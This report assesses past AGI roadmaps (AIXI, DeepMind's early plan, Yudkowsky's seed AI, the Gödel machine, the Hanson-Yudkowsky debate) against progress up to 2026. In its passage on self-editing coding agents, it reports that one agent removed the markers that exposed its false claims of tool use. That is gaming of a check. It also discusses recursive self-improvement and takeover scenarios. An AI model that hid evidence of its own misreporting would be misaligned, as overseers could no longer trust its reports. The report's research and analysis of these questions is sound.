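This report doesn't judge Sandberg and Bostrom on where progress came from, because they allowed that AI might overtake emulation, as it has. They expected emulations of small animals to come before those of large ones, and Markram planned a rodent brain before a human one, but nobody has emulated any animal yet. The slower of the roadmap's computing forecasts was good, and Sandberg and Bostrom were right that scanning would need far more funding. But they named computing power as one of the most likely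 obstacles, and the shortage of data has been a bigger problem.

It is fair to hold Markram to his predicted date even though he lost control of the Human Brain Project. He also led Blue Brain for almost twenty years, and it never came close to simulating a whole rodent brain.

Hawkins was partly right about the source of progress, because he made prediction central. He estimated that the cortex's 32 trillion synapses would fit in about 8 terabytes of memory, at two bits each. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes at common levels of precision, so his estimate was within a factor of ten of that, but he did not foresee how much computing it would take to train one.

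## AIXI and DeepMind's early plan

Hawkins looked for the brain's method of prediction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, had already worked out an ideal method for a predictor with unlimited computing power. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it from predicting to acting and called the result AIXI. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Nobody can run AIXI, but it influenced Hutter's doctoral student Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

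### Predicting with every program

Solomonoff treated any series of data as the output of an unknown computer program. His method considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, weights each by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, and combines their predictions of what comes next. The weight is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves it. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) traces the method to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits and Occam's preference for the simplest.

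*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Legg and Hutter, uses the series 2, 4, 6, 8 as an example. Most people expect 10 next, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four positions *k*, and then 58. Here is how the vote would go with one more candidate and some invented lengths:

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of the vote | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
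| Double the position | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 94.1% | 10 |
| Repeat 2, 4, 6, 8 for ever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 5.9% | 2 |
| Use the long formula | 30 bits | About 1 in a billion | Less than 0.0001% | 58 |

If the next number is 10, the other two programs drop out. Solomonoff proved that the predictions quickly approach the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data.

### Choosing an action

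AIXI acts in cycles. In each one it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It chooses its action by this formula, where the braces show what each max or Σ ranges over:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^−ℓ(q)

- *k* is the current cycle and *m* is the last one in the agent's life.
- *a* is an action, such as moving a limb, *o* is an observation, such as a camera image, and *r* is a reward, such as 1 for winning a game of chess.
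- *q* is a program that might be running the agent's world, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits.
- *U* is a computer that can run any program. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the series of observations and rewards that *q* would produce in response to those actions.
- Each Σ adds up the possible outcomes, and each max picks the best action at that point. "Arg max" means the action that gives the highest total.

The last sum is Solomonoff's vote with actions added, and it covers only programs that reproduce everything the agent has experienced so far. The rest of the formula covers the steps from now to the end of the agent's life, alternating between the agent's choices and the world's responses, as a chess program alternates between moves and replies.

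Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and must bet on the next number in the series above. A correct bet on 10 earns a reward of 1, and a correct bet on 2 earns a reward of 20. The expected rewards are 0.941 × 1 = 0.94 for 10 and 0.059 × 20 = 1.18 for 2, so AIXI bets on 2, even though 10 is 16 times as likely.

### Why nobody can run it

To calculate the weights, a machine would have to know what every possible program outputs. Some programs run for ever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) therefore defined a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits that take up to *t* steps per cycle. Its computing time per cycle is of the order of *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 100 bits, enough for about a dozen letters of text, that is at least 10³⁰ steps. A supercomputer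 performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) made the idea practical by simplifying it much further. Its agent samples a limited number of possible futures instead of considering all of them. It also replaces the set of all programs with trees that predict the next bit from the most recent bits. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) identifies this replacement as the main difference from AIXI's formula.

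On an ordinary workstation, the agent came close to the best possible results in several small mazes, a poker game with three cards, and tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random. It needed 500,000 cycles of experience for tic-tac-toe and 5 million for poker. It also played a version of Pac-Man in which it received 16 bits about nearby walls, food and ghosts instead of the screen image. It learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. The paper calls it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

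### Measuring intelligence and compressing Wikipedia

Legg and Hutter turned the same mathematics into a measure of intelligence, which they defined informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ{μ in E} 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Suppose a simple game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 10. A general learner that earns 0.5 in the simple game gets 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.0625 for it, while a chess program that earns the full 1 at chess gets only 1 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.001. Deep Blue would therefore score lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. AIXI has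 the highest possible score by definition.

*K* is not computable either, so in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg looked for a practical test based on the measure. Tests of this kind have ranked simple agents consistently.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the measure's appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is partly right, because simplicity depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length of an environment's shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 100 bits changes the environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen language could make AIXI stick to one routine because it assigns a high probability to disaster if it does anything else. They also showed that every agent, however badly it performs,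 is optimal in one of the senses in which Hutter had proved AIXI optimal.

Hutter's other practical idea was a prize, launched in 2006, for compressing an extract of Wikipedia into the smallest possible file. Good compression requires good prediction. A program that gives the next symbol a probability *p* can store that symbol in about −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit if *p* is 1/2 and about 10 bits if *p* is 1/1,000. To predict Wikipedia well, a program must pick up much of what the articles are about. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the contest as a cheap way to get researchers working towards AGI. Text prediction was an unusual approach to general AI in 2006, and it later proved very productive.

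### The plan behind DeepMind

In his 2008 doctoral thesis, Legg acknowledged that no attempt to scale AIXI down had come close to its power. He thought a breakthrough might be more likely to come from finding an elegant algorithm that could efficiently predict many kinds of sequences instead. The transformer fits that description fairly well, although its inventors were mainly trying to improve translation.

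Legg then joined the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience centre at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a former games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis has often summarised its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The company set out to build general learning programs, train them by reinforcement learning in games, and use ideas from neuroscience. Games suited this because they supply a score and can run much faster than real life.

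Legg explained the neuroscience part in the comments on his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. People had often told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He replied that the brain seems to use a form of it, the reward-prediction method, and that each such hint narrows the search for a working design. He did not expect neuroscientists to explain the cortex soon, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce layered generative models powerful enough to do what the cortex does. Generative models learn to produce data like their training data. GPT-3, a generative model with 96 layers, appeared about ten and a half years later.

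### Games first, then text

In 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of the AIXI approximation could probably do it. DeepMind's Atari program came close to this goal in 2015. Joel Veness and David Silver had worked on both programs, but the Atari program used a neural network where the AIXI approximation used prediction trees. It reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of its 49 games. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, because a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, and random play almost never produces such a series.

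AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind had first trained its network to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by reinforcement learning in games against itself. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games in 2017 and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. These are the best results anyone has achieved by maximising reward from scratch.

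DeepMind's game-playing systems did not lead directly to general AI. Go has fixed rules, a perfect simulator and a clear result at the end of every game, which ordinary work rarely has. From 2018, OpenAI's GPT models showed that a network trained to predict text could acquire many abilities without separate training for each. DeepMind built large language models too, but OpenAI's ChatGPT took the lead with the public in 2022. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to work on Google's own models.

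Reinforcement learning returned, first in training on human feedback and then in reasoning models. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's method with a pretrained language model to write proofs in Lean, and helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Today's recipe of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning resembles the original AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero, because the original also learned from human data first.

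### Prediction did better than reward from scratch

Pretraining is very close to what Solomonoff and Hutter had in mind. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) explains that lowering a language model's prediction error is mathematically the same as shortening the compressed text. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI used compression to explain why learning from unlabelled data works.

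Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested how far this goes. Hutter and Veness were among the researchers. They used DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs and recordings of speech:

| Data | Chinchilla | Standard compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of photographs | 43.4% of original size | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Recorded speech | 16.4% of original size | 30.3% (FLAC) |

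A text model that beats compressors designed for pictures and sound has evidently learned something about patterns in general. But these figures leave out the model's size. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompression program, so Chinchilla could not win it.

Defenders of the theory have a good answer to this. The sender and the receiver could both start with the same short training program and an untrained network. After each piece of text, both would train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the sender would not have to transmit the trained network. The message's length would be that of the short program plus the bits needed to correct the prediction errors made during training. Measured this way, a huge network can be a compact description of its data, although producing it takes an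 enormous amount of computing.

The equivalence between prediction and compression doesn't by itself show that either produces intelligence. Delétang and colleagues also turned gzip, a common file-compression program, into a text generator, and nobody would call gzip intelligent. Researchers had to train large models to discover that better prediction brings better reasoning.

Maximising reward from scratch has worked on far fewer problems. One reason is that a reward carries little information. A game of Go ends with a single result, while a passage of 1,000 tokens gives a language model about 1,000 predictions to learn from. LeCun made a similar argument in 2016. The other reason is that rewards can be too rare to learn from, as in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining largely solves this problem for reasoning models.

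Not all of this failure can be attributed to AIXI. Its formula predicts observations as well as rewards, so an AIXI agent would learn a lot even from a game it kept losing, and the theory allows a library to be the first thing the agent observes. DeepMind's Atari program learned only to estimate future scores, so it was further from the theory than a language model is. Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that human data will run out and that the next big gains will come from agents learning from their own experience. Progress since o1 gives their argument some support, but the agents behind that progress still start from human text.

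### Does the theory predict anything?

Hutter wrote in 2012 that his theory lets researchers regard existing approaches to AI as approximations of one ideal. This appeals to theorists, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If prediction trees had beaten neural networks, that would also have counted as a success for AIXI. A funder who fully accepted the theory in 2005 would still not have known which learning program to fund.

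Logic has no direct role in AIXI. Hutter expected a learning agent to develop logical reasoning if that helped it earn rewards, while Lenat expected people to supply the reasoning methods and most of the early knowledge. Reasoning models turned out much closer to Hutter's view, because they learned to reason from human text and rewards for correct answers.

AIXI's biggest omission is any limit on computing power. The two largest causes of progress since 2012 were more training compute and a network that used it well. Hutter thought his theory had solved AI's conceptual problems and left "only" the computational ones, but solving those turned out to be most of the work.

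### Legg's date

Legg did not derive his date from AIXI. In the 2009 post he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he worked out the probabilities more carefully, 2025 remained the most likely year, the average was 2028, and he was 90% confident it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, who writes about AI forecasting, replied that to justify such a narrow range, Legg needed to explain why other experts disagreed.

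The date depended heavily on hardware trends, as Moravec's and Kurzweil's did. Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, and Frontier reached that speed in 2022. But he also concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would have taken about three years on the machine he forecast for 2020, even at full speed the whole time.

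At the end of 2011, Shane Legg predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could also solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, separate programs had most of these abilities, but no single system did. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, came closest. It used one network to play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound. It learned almost entirely by predicting what came next in recorded examples, without maximising a reward.

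Legg's more recent forecasts are close to the one from 2009. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI three to six years later, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In November 2026, according to Digg, he provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as having the full range of human mental abilities, so his forecast is bolder than Legg's.

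Neither man is a neutral judge of his own company's field. Still, hardly any AI researcher in 2009 would have named a year this close to what the leading laboratories now expect, and Legg has barely changed his prediction since about 1999.

### How AIXI and DeepMind's plan score

| Question | AIXI | DeepMind's early plan |
|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | Partly right: prediction, but nothing about scale | Partly right: learned networks and rewards, but not games |
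| Order of abilities | Made no claim | Partly right: games came first but did not lead to the rest |
| Resources | Made no claim | Partly right: the hardware trend, but not the computing needed for training |
| Date | Made no claim | Not yet decided |
| Survival of parts | Partly right: prediction and reward, but not the search through programs | Partly right: reinforcement learning, but on top of pretraining |

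The verdict on the order of progress reflects Legg's answer in 2011 when an interviewer asked which milestone would mean that human-level AI was within five years. He said a machine would be getting close when it could learn a really wide range of games from what it saw and transfer its understanding between them. The Atari program learned the games but didn't transfer its understanding. Language models were the first systems to transfer knowledge across a wide range of tasks, and they learned to do it mostly from text.

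## Yudkowsky's self-improving program and Hanson's reply

DeepMind's programs learned from experience, but people still designed and improved the learning methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher at the Singularity Institute, wanted a program that would do that work itself. The institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hoped in the 2000s to build one. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one program could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it publicly from 2008. Part of their argument is now a practical matter, because AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, a leading AI company.

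### A mind in five levels

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described the mind he wanted to build. The paper came out in 2007, in a book that Goertzel co-edited. The design has five levels, and each depends on the one below:

1. **Code.** Programmers write the programs and data structures.
2. **Senses.** These systems pick out features of some kind of input, as vision picks out edges and movement. They need not copy human senses, since a young AI might live in a simulated world.
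3. **Concepts.** The AI learns patterns such as "red" from experience and stores them.
4. **Thoughts.** The AI combines concepts, much as a sentence does, to build or change a mental image.
5. **Deliberation.** Sequences of thoughts explain, predict, plan and design.

Yudkowsky's main example was a triangular light bulb. When asked to imagine one, he pictured a glass pyramid with smooth edges. In less than a second, he had applied "triangular" to the bulb's shape rather than its colour, turned the flat triangle into a solid, and smoothed the edges because sharp glass cuts people. A program that stores "triangular" and "light bulb" only as labels cannot combine them this way.

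Yudkowsky compared symbolic AI to building an adding machine without knowing how addition works. The builders store every sum as a separate fact, which takes about 18 billion billion entries for 32-bit numbers. A computer chip does the same job with a few rules for combining bits. He thought projects like Cyc made the same mistake with common sense by storing conclusions that a mind should work out from lower-level processes.

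Yudkowsky was right that an AI should learn its concepts from experience. But he also accused the field of "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would produce intelligence, and wanted many specialised parts instead. Language models learned their concepts with one kind of network and, at first, one training goal, which is much closer to the single process he warned against than to the many parts he wanted.

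### Seed AI

Yudkowsky meant the five levels to support a seed AI, his term for an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, each improvement helps the AI find the next one.

He contrasted this with human culture. Knowledge has grown faster and faster because knowing more makes it easier to learn more, but the brains doing the learning have hardly changed in 50,000 years. A seed AI would also improve its own ability to make further improvements.

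Yudkowsky did not expect this to work from a standing start. He described four stages in the balance between the AI and its programmers:

1. The AI can only tidy up code, like the standard tools that make programs run faster.
2. It understands and improves a few of its own parts, but this hardly speeds up the project.
3. It does a significant share of the work, while nearly all the creative progress still comes from people.
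4. It makes the same kinds of improvement as people do, but people are better at it.

Past a certain point, the AI might keep improving without help. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes, where the result depends less on the size of the first domino than on whether each one can knock over the next. He admitted that nobody knew where this point was or how fast the AI would improve beyond it.

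Yudkowsky also expected programming to be a strength of AI. He compared human programmers, who have no sense organ for code, to blind painters. He thought an AI with such a sense might program better than people before it matched them at most other things. AI did become very good at programming early, but it had no special sense for code and learned mostly from code that people had written.

### The Gödel machine

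Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, gave self-improvement an exact mathematical form. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is worth making:

1. Programmers supply an ordinary program for acting in the world, such as a reinforcement learning method, and a second program that searches for proofs.
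2. They also supply axioms. These describe the machine's hardware, its own starting code, what is known about its environment, and the rewards and costs of what it does.
3. The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof. The proof must show that making the change now leads to more expected reward than leaving the code alone.
4. When the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine makes the change, which may replace the searcher too.

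Suppose the machine has a million steps left and earns 1 point every 100 steps, for a total of 10,000 points. Installing a new version would take 10,000 steps, after which it would earn 1 point every 50 steps, for a total of 990,000 ÷ 50 = 19,800 points. The higher total is not enough to justify the change, because the old version could keep searching and might find something even better. The proof has to account for this possibility, which is why Schmidhuber could show that any change the machine makes is the best one available, given its axioms and resources.

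The machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, however good. Schmidhuber acknowledged this limit, which follows partly from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of axioms covering arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The practical problem is much worse, because nobody could have proved in 2017 that the transformer would learn more from web pages than an LSTM. Researchers instead trained both and compared them.

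If these designs were right, AI researchers mainly lacked an understanding of intelligence. A small team with the right insight could build the first version, and the program would then make much of the remaining improvement itself.

### His views on hardware and neural networks

Yudkowsky's view of hardware changed. In 2002 he called intelligence "more software than hardware", but he still listed the brain's raw computing power as a probable human advantage over AI on foreseeable machines. By 2008, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate's predictions, he roughly estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that perhaps a 1996 one could too.

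A good desktop in 2008 performed perhaps 50 billion operations a second. It had too little memory to run Kimi K2.6, but with enough it could have produced about one token a second. Carrying out the 10²⁶ operations of a large training run would have taken it some 60 million years. Yudkowsky was talking about an ideal design, so this doesn't prove him wrong about what is possible, but it does make his estimate a very bad guide to what developers would need.

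His 2002 paper was mostly dismissive of neural networks. He called them "generically intelligent", meaning that with enough computing power they could learn any problem where small changes lead gradually towards a solution. He did not think they were generally intelligent, and joked that the early ones resembled an earthworm's brain at most. He also noted that they are easier to train than ordinary code, because a small change to a network usually does little damage.

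In the November 2008 post "Logical or Connectionist AI?", Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years, meaning that they had not yet succeeded. He added that this alone did not justify any particular conclusion, but he objected to people calling such an old idea revolutionary. In a post a few weeks later, he argued against trying to build intelligence without understanding it.

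Yudkowsky evidently expected much less from deep learning than it delivered, although some readers think he was only attacking the bad argument that neural networks must work because brains are networks. He has since written that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued for to Hanson.

### The debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts from 2008 and a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a local jump in which one AI becomes far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours. He thought AI at the time might be roughly ten insights away from this point, and he imagined the jump happening to "a brain in a box in a basement".

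Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that secretly develops tools for improving its own tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a huge head start and understood where computers were going, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

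Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's improvements did not feed back strongly enough into the team's abilities. He argued that better text-editing tools did not improve the team's brains, whereas a seed AI would improve the system that does its thinking.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A few crucial design choices widen the gap, while leaked information and shared standards narrow it. He expected AI to develop as most industries do, with many companies and AIs improving together as they traded with and copied each other.

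### What happened

| Subject | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Much less important than algorithms | Successes come when cheaper hardware lets old methods run harder | Hanson |
| Sharing | Hard between AIs, so gains stay local | Designs converge and gains spread | Hanson |
| Human knowledge | A good design can skip much of it | Essential | Hanson, so far |
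| Insights | A few large ones | A few large ones and very many small ones | Unclear |
| Cyc | Almost no chance | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| What comes first | AI | Brain emulation, slightly more likely | Yudkowsky, so far |

Computing power is the most important row, and Yudkowsky was wrong about it. GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, which no team in a basement could afford. Companies now pay for such training from their sales. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, three times the figure a year earlier.

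No project has left the others behind, either. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable AI models released in the United States in 2025, 30 in China and 5 in South Korea. Improvements also spread quickly. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model. Some commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* object that companies mostly train new models from scratch instead of passing learned knowledge between them. That's a fair point about the models, but methods spread easily and are enough to let rivals catch up.

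The role of human knowledge is harder to judge. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson called this very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly. DeepMind's later StarCraft program did start from human games. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives OpenAI's Dota 2 program as a second example, but that program learned by playing against itself. Language models are better evidence for Hanson, because they are far more general than any of these programs and learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

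The review leans towards Hanson on insights too, partly because OpenAI's Sam Altman described GPT-4 as the result of hundreds of small improvements. The best evidence for Yudkowsky's view comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the transformer and the rebalancing of model size against data accounted for most of the gain in efficiency. But the full benefit of those two ideas appeared only with a huge increase in computing power.

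In a later discussion, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out even further to his side of the debate than he had argued, because GPT-3 had a simpler design than he expected and generalised more widely. The review found no clear prediction of this kind in the debate. It scores Hanson a little higher overall, mainly because of computing power. Hanson has not changed his position much either, and in a 2023 post, "AI Risk, Again", he still considered a sudden local takeover unlikely.

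### Programs that edit themselves

Self-editing programs became practical once language models could write code. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) starts with a coding agent built around a language model. It works in a loop:

1. It picks an agent from an archive.
2. That agent changes its own software, for example by adding a better tool for editing files.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
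4. It keeps working versions in the archive, including some that are not the best so far, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants.

Self-improving programs now test changes to their own code instead of proving, as Schmidhuber proposed, that the changes will help. Over 80 rounds, one such program raised its score on a test of real software repairs from 20% to 50%. But a test is easier to fool than a proof. In one experiment, researchers rewarded agents for no longer falsely reporting that they had used a tool, and one agent removed the markers that revealed the false reports.

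The agent's language model stayed the same throughout, as did the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes.

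### AI that trains its successor

The more important kind of self-improvement is indirect, because most of a language model's ability is in its connection strengths. Neither people nor the model can rewrite those line by line as they would a program. An AI can instead write training code, run experiments and prepare data for the next model. The company then has to train that model, which takes a lot of time and equipment. This makes the loop much slower than the one Yudkowsky imagined, and much harder to keep secret in a basement.

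Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of deciding what to do next at difficult points in real research projects. Anthropic's model Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Claude's share of the company's code has since passed 90%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

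These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the last one relies on ratings by its own models. Writing code is also only part of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports a more useful measure from the company's August risk report, which found that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. In Yudkowsky's terms, Anthropic seems to be around the third or fourth stage.

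### Would computing power hold it back?

Some researchers think AI could soon improve AI software so quickly that progress explodes even without new chips. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identified the key issue as how much more thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself.

A simple model shows why this return matters. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research done so far doubles the efficiency of AI software *r* times. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, they take 24 and 48 months, and progress keeps slowing. The dividing line is an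 *r* of 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of it.

The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would no more than double its speed.

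Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. According to Infobae's account of an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But the August report had put the speedup in research at less than double. Slow experiments may not be the only reason for the gap, since people also have to review the code and decide what to try.

Better researchers could get around part of the bottleneck by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. But small experiments can mislead, as they would have with the transformer. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate whether research effort can make up for scarce computing power. Their results suggested that it can under one version of their model, but hardly at all under another, which allowed for the growing size of the most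 advanced experiments.

Limits on computing power will probably slow a software explosion, but this evidence is too weak to rule one out. Anthropic takes the possibility seriously. The Decoder describes one of the company's scenarios, in which AI fully takes over its own development and only computing power limits the pace.

### How the two sides score

| Question | Seed AI | Gödel machine | Hanson |
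|---|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | Wrong: one kind of network at large scale, not a designed set of parts | Wrong: researchers tested improvements instead of proving them | Partly right: computing power and shared knowledge, but not Cyc's kind of knowledge |
| Order of abilities | Partly right: programming came early, but language did not need senses first | Made no claim | Not yet decided: neither general AI nor human brain emulation exists |
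| Resources | Wrong: far more than a desktop computer and a small team | Made no claim | Right: vast computing power and human knowledge, though he gave no figures |
| Date | Made no claim | Made no claim | Made no claim |
| Survival of parts | Partly right: AI helps to build its successors, but not by rewriting itself level by level | Wrong: no leading system waits for a proof before it changes | Made no claim |

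Yudkowsky declined to give a date, so he didn't get one wrong. In a 2013 paper quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he wrote, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". His main prediction, the sudden jump, cannot be judged yet because it concerns what happens once AI can improve itself without people, and in 2026 people still direct most of the work.

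## Roadmaps written between 2015 and 2019

When Yudkowsky and Hanson began their debate, neural networks had few famous successes. By 2015 they could recognise photographs and learn Atari games, so researchers writing new blueprints had to explain what neural networks still lacked. Lenat had made a similar argument about common sense decades earlier, but these researchers accepted that learning worked. Most of the gaps they named were real, and many have since closed, though usually not in the way the researchers proposed.

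### A kindergarten for machines

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, proposed to school a machine in a simulated world made of text. The Learner, the program being trained, starts as a blank slate. A scripted Teacher sets tasks and gives rewards of 1 or −1. The Environment is a grid of cells with walls, apples and pears, and it obeys a few exact commands. The lessons build on each other:

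1. The Learner repeats characters, then words, then whole commands. At first it produces gibberish, and it earns a reward only when a correct command reaches the Environment.
2. The command must now have the intended effect. If a wall blocks the way, the reward has to wait.
3. The Teacher asks the Learner to pick "an object". The Learner tries every name it knows, and later discovers that looking first is faster.
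4. The Teacher rewards two moves in a row and explains that this is called "move two times". The Learner should soon be able to turn left three times without much extra training.
5. The Learner finds out that asking how to find an apple is quicker than wandering around.

After this schooling, the machine would read the web and work for people. Mikolov and colleagues expected each new skill to need less coaching than the last, because the Learner would keep old skills in a long-term memory and combine them. They considered this memory the key component and wanted it to grow new units as needed. They doubted that a fixed model with "immensely large capacity" would develop a useful structure by itself.

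The systems that worked were roughly very large fixed models. Language models also reversed the curriculum in "A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence" by reading an enormous amount of text before receiving rewards from teachers. In 2013, Mikolov had helped invent a popular method for learning word meanings from raw text. The roadmap mentions such methods, but only as something the Learner could use once it had learned to read.

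The roadmap was much better at predicting what the machine would be like to use. Its account of a bridge between ordinary language and a computer's commands, which could eventually automate programming, describes a coding agent well. It contains far less about how to build the Learner, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice complained that it lacked concrete suggestions for some critical elements.

In GoodAI's similar 2016 framework, a system would gradually collect skills under a teacher's guidance and reuse them. OpenAI's technical goals, published the same year, were to measure progress, build a household robot, build an agent that understands language, and solve many games with a single agent. OpenAI later closed its robotics team, partly because robot data was scarce, and became famous for its work on the language goal.

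### Learning a letter and a video game

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, listed abilities that people have and that the networks of the time mostly lacked:

- Intuitive physics is the expectation that objects persist, stay solid and move along smooth paths. Infants have some of it by two months.
- Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs.
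- Compositionality is the ability to build new ideas from familiar parts, such as a strange vehicle from wheels, a platform and handlebars.
- Causality here means having a model of how the world produces what one sees.
- Learning to learn means using earlier tasks to pick up a new one faster.

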